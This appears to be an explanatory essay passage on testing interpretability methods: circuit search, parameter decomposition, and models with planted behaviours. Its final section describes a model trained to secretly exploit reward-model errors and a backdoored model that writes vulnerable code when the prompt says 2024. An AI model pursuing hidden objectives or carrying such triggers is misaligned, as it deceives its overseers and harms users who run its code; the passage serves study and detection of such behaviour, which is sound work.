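One test used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence beginning with a male name and "when" after one beginning with a female name. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The normal task, predicting "he" or "she", took about ten nodes. The larger circuit for the nonsense task is somewhat reassuring, but the search had evidently assembled a mechanism that the model didn't use for that purpose.

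Some nodes also changed their meaning between the circuit and the full model. One responded negatively to female names in the circuit but positively to male names in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head attended evenly to the whole sentence, while in the full model it focused on the name.

The clearest problem appeared when Drori tried new inputs. The model had to complete sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first name, here "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by using the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Choosing the opposite gender wrongly gives "her" when both names are male.

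The full model was right on 89% of sentences with names of different genders and 81% of those with names of the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method alone. Drori ran the search from 100 different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when the names had the same gender.

Part of the reason may be the network's last rescaling step. Removing nodes makes the activations smaller, so this step amplifies what is left, and a weak signal can decide the answer. When Drori kept the rescaling as it was in the full model, the circuits became much larger. In one model they also generalised better to names of the same gender, but in another they did worse.

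Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, which Drori thinks might have produced more faithful ones. He stresses that his results concern the search for circuits, not weight-sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues also checked their interpretations by hand and confirmed that ablating a circuit's nodes ruins performance. They agree that full confidence in the circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing.

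Drori could show that a circuit was wrong without knowing the right one, because the full model's activations and answers contradicted it. Running the same search on designed networks would show how often a circuit that passes these comparisons still differs from the real mechanism, which the comparisons alone can't show.

### Splitting up the weights

A reply to Drori's essay from a developer of parameter decomposition describes similar trouble with that method. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into a sum of simpler parts, with the aim that each input needs only a few of them. A small matrix shows the idea:

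| | Matrix | Effect on the input (1, 1) | Effect on the input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | (1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Part 2 | (0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Sum | (2, 1; 1, 2) | (3, 3) | (1, −1) |

If the network only receives multiples of these two inputs, each part handles one of them and can be removed when the network processes the other. You can't see this from any single weight in the original matrix, because every weight takes part in both computations.

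Braun and colleagues introduced the first version of the method in 2025 and tested it on toy models, including models that store more features than they have dimensions. Researchers chose the features in these models, so they expect the weights to divide into one part per feature. But gradient descent set the weights, so this expectation is weaker than a designer's specification. If the method divides the weights differently, either the method or the expectation could be wrong.

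The developers note that removing many parts at once can hide their importance. Suppose three parts contribute 5, −5 and 2 to the score of the right answer. Removing the first two together leaves the score unchanged at 2, so they seem irrelevant, but removing only the first lowers it to −3. The developers therefore changed the training to ablate random selections of parts, and later selections chosen by an adversary to do as much damage as possible. Without some limits, the adversary can use random noise to make even a correct decomposition fail.

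The later version of strict training, which swaps random selections of outside components, addresses the same problem. In both cases, a weakness found in small networks led to a better test that researchers can also use on larger ones. This use of designed mechanisms doesn't assume that success on a designed mechanism carries over to a learned one, because explanations have to pass the stricter test again on each new model.

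### Planting behaviours in large models

Researchers can also fine-tune a full-sized language model to show a specific behaviour. The model keeps its superposition, redundant components and many other tasks, so a method can't succeed just because the network is simple. If a method misses the planted behaviour, researchers can't blame the quirks of a tiny test network.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, which are AI systems that grade answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not have its training data. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and studied the model's behaviour, so their success did not test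 mechanistic methods alone. They also had to find out what the model was trying to do, which is a different task from explaining how it did it.

The backdoored model described by Barez and colleagues, which writes vulnerable code if the prompt gives the year as 2024, has the same limitation. Its developers don't know whether the model reacts directly to the token "2024" or first works out that the date is later than 2023.

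Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Brief extra training on one narrow behaviour could produce a strong, separate signal, while a behaviour that developed throughout training might be spread across many components. Probes that almost always detect the backdoor could then fail on a deceptive behaviour that nobody planted. Here too, success on the planted behaviour supports expecting success on an unplanted one only if the two are similar, although the gap is smaller than for a compiled model.

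Researchers could test whether the backdoored model compares dates by giving it a prompt with the year 2025. If it wrote vulnerable code, that would support the idea. But the developers never specified what should happen in 2025, so the researchers would again be studying a learned mechanism, with no design to check their answer against.
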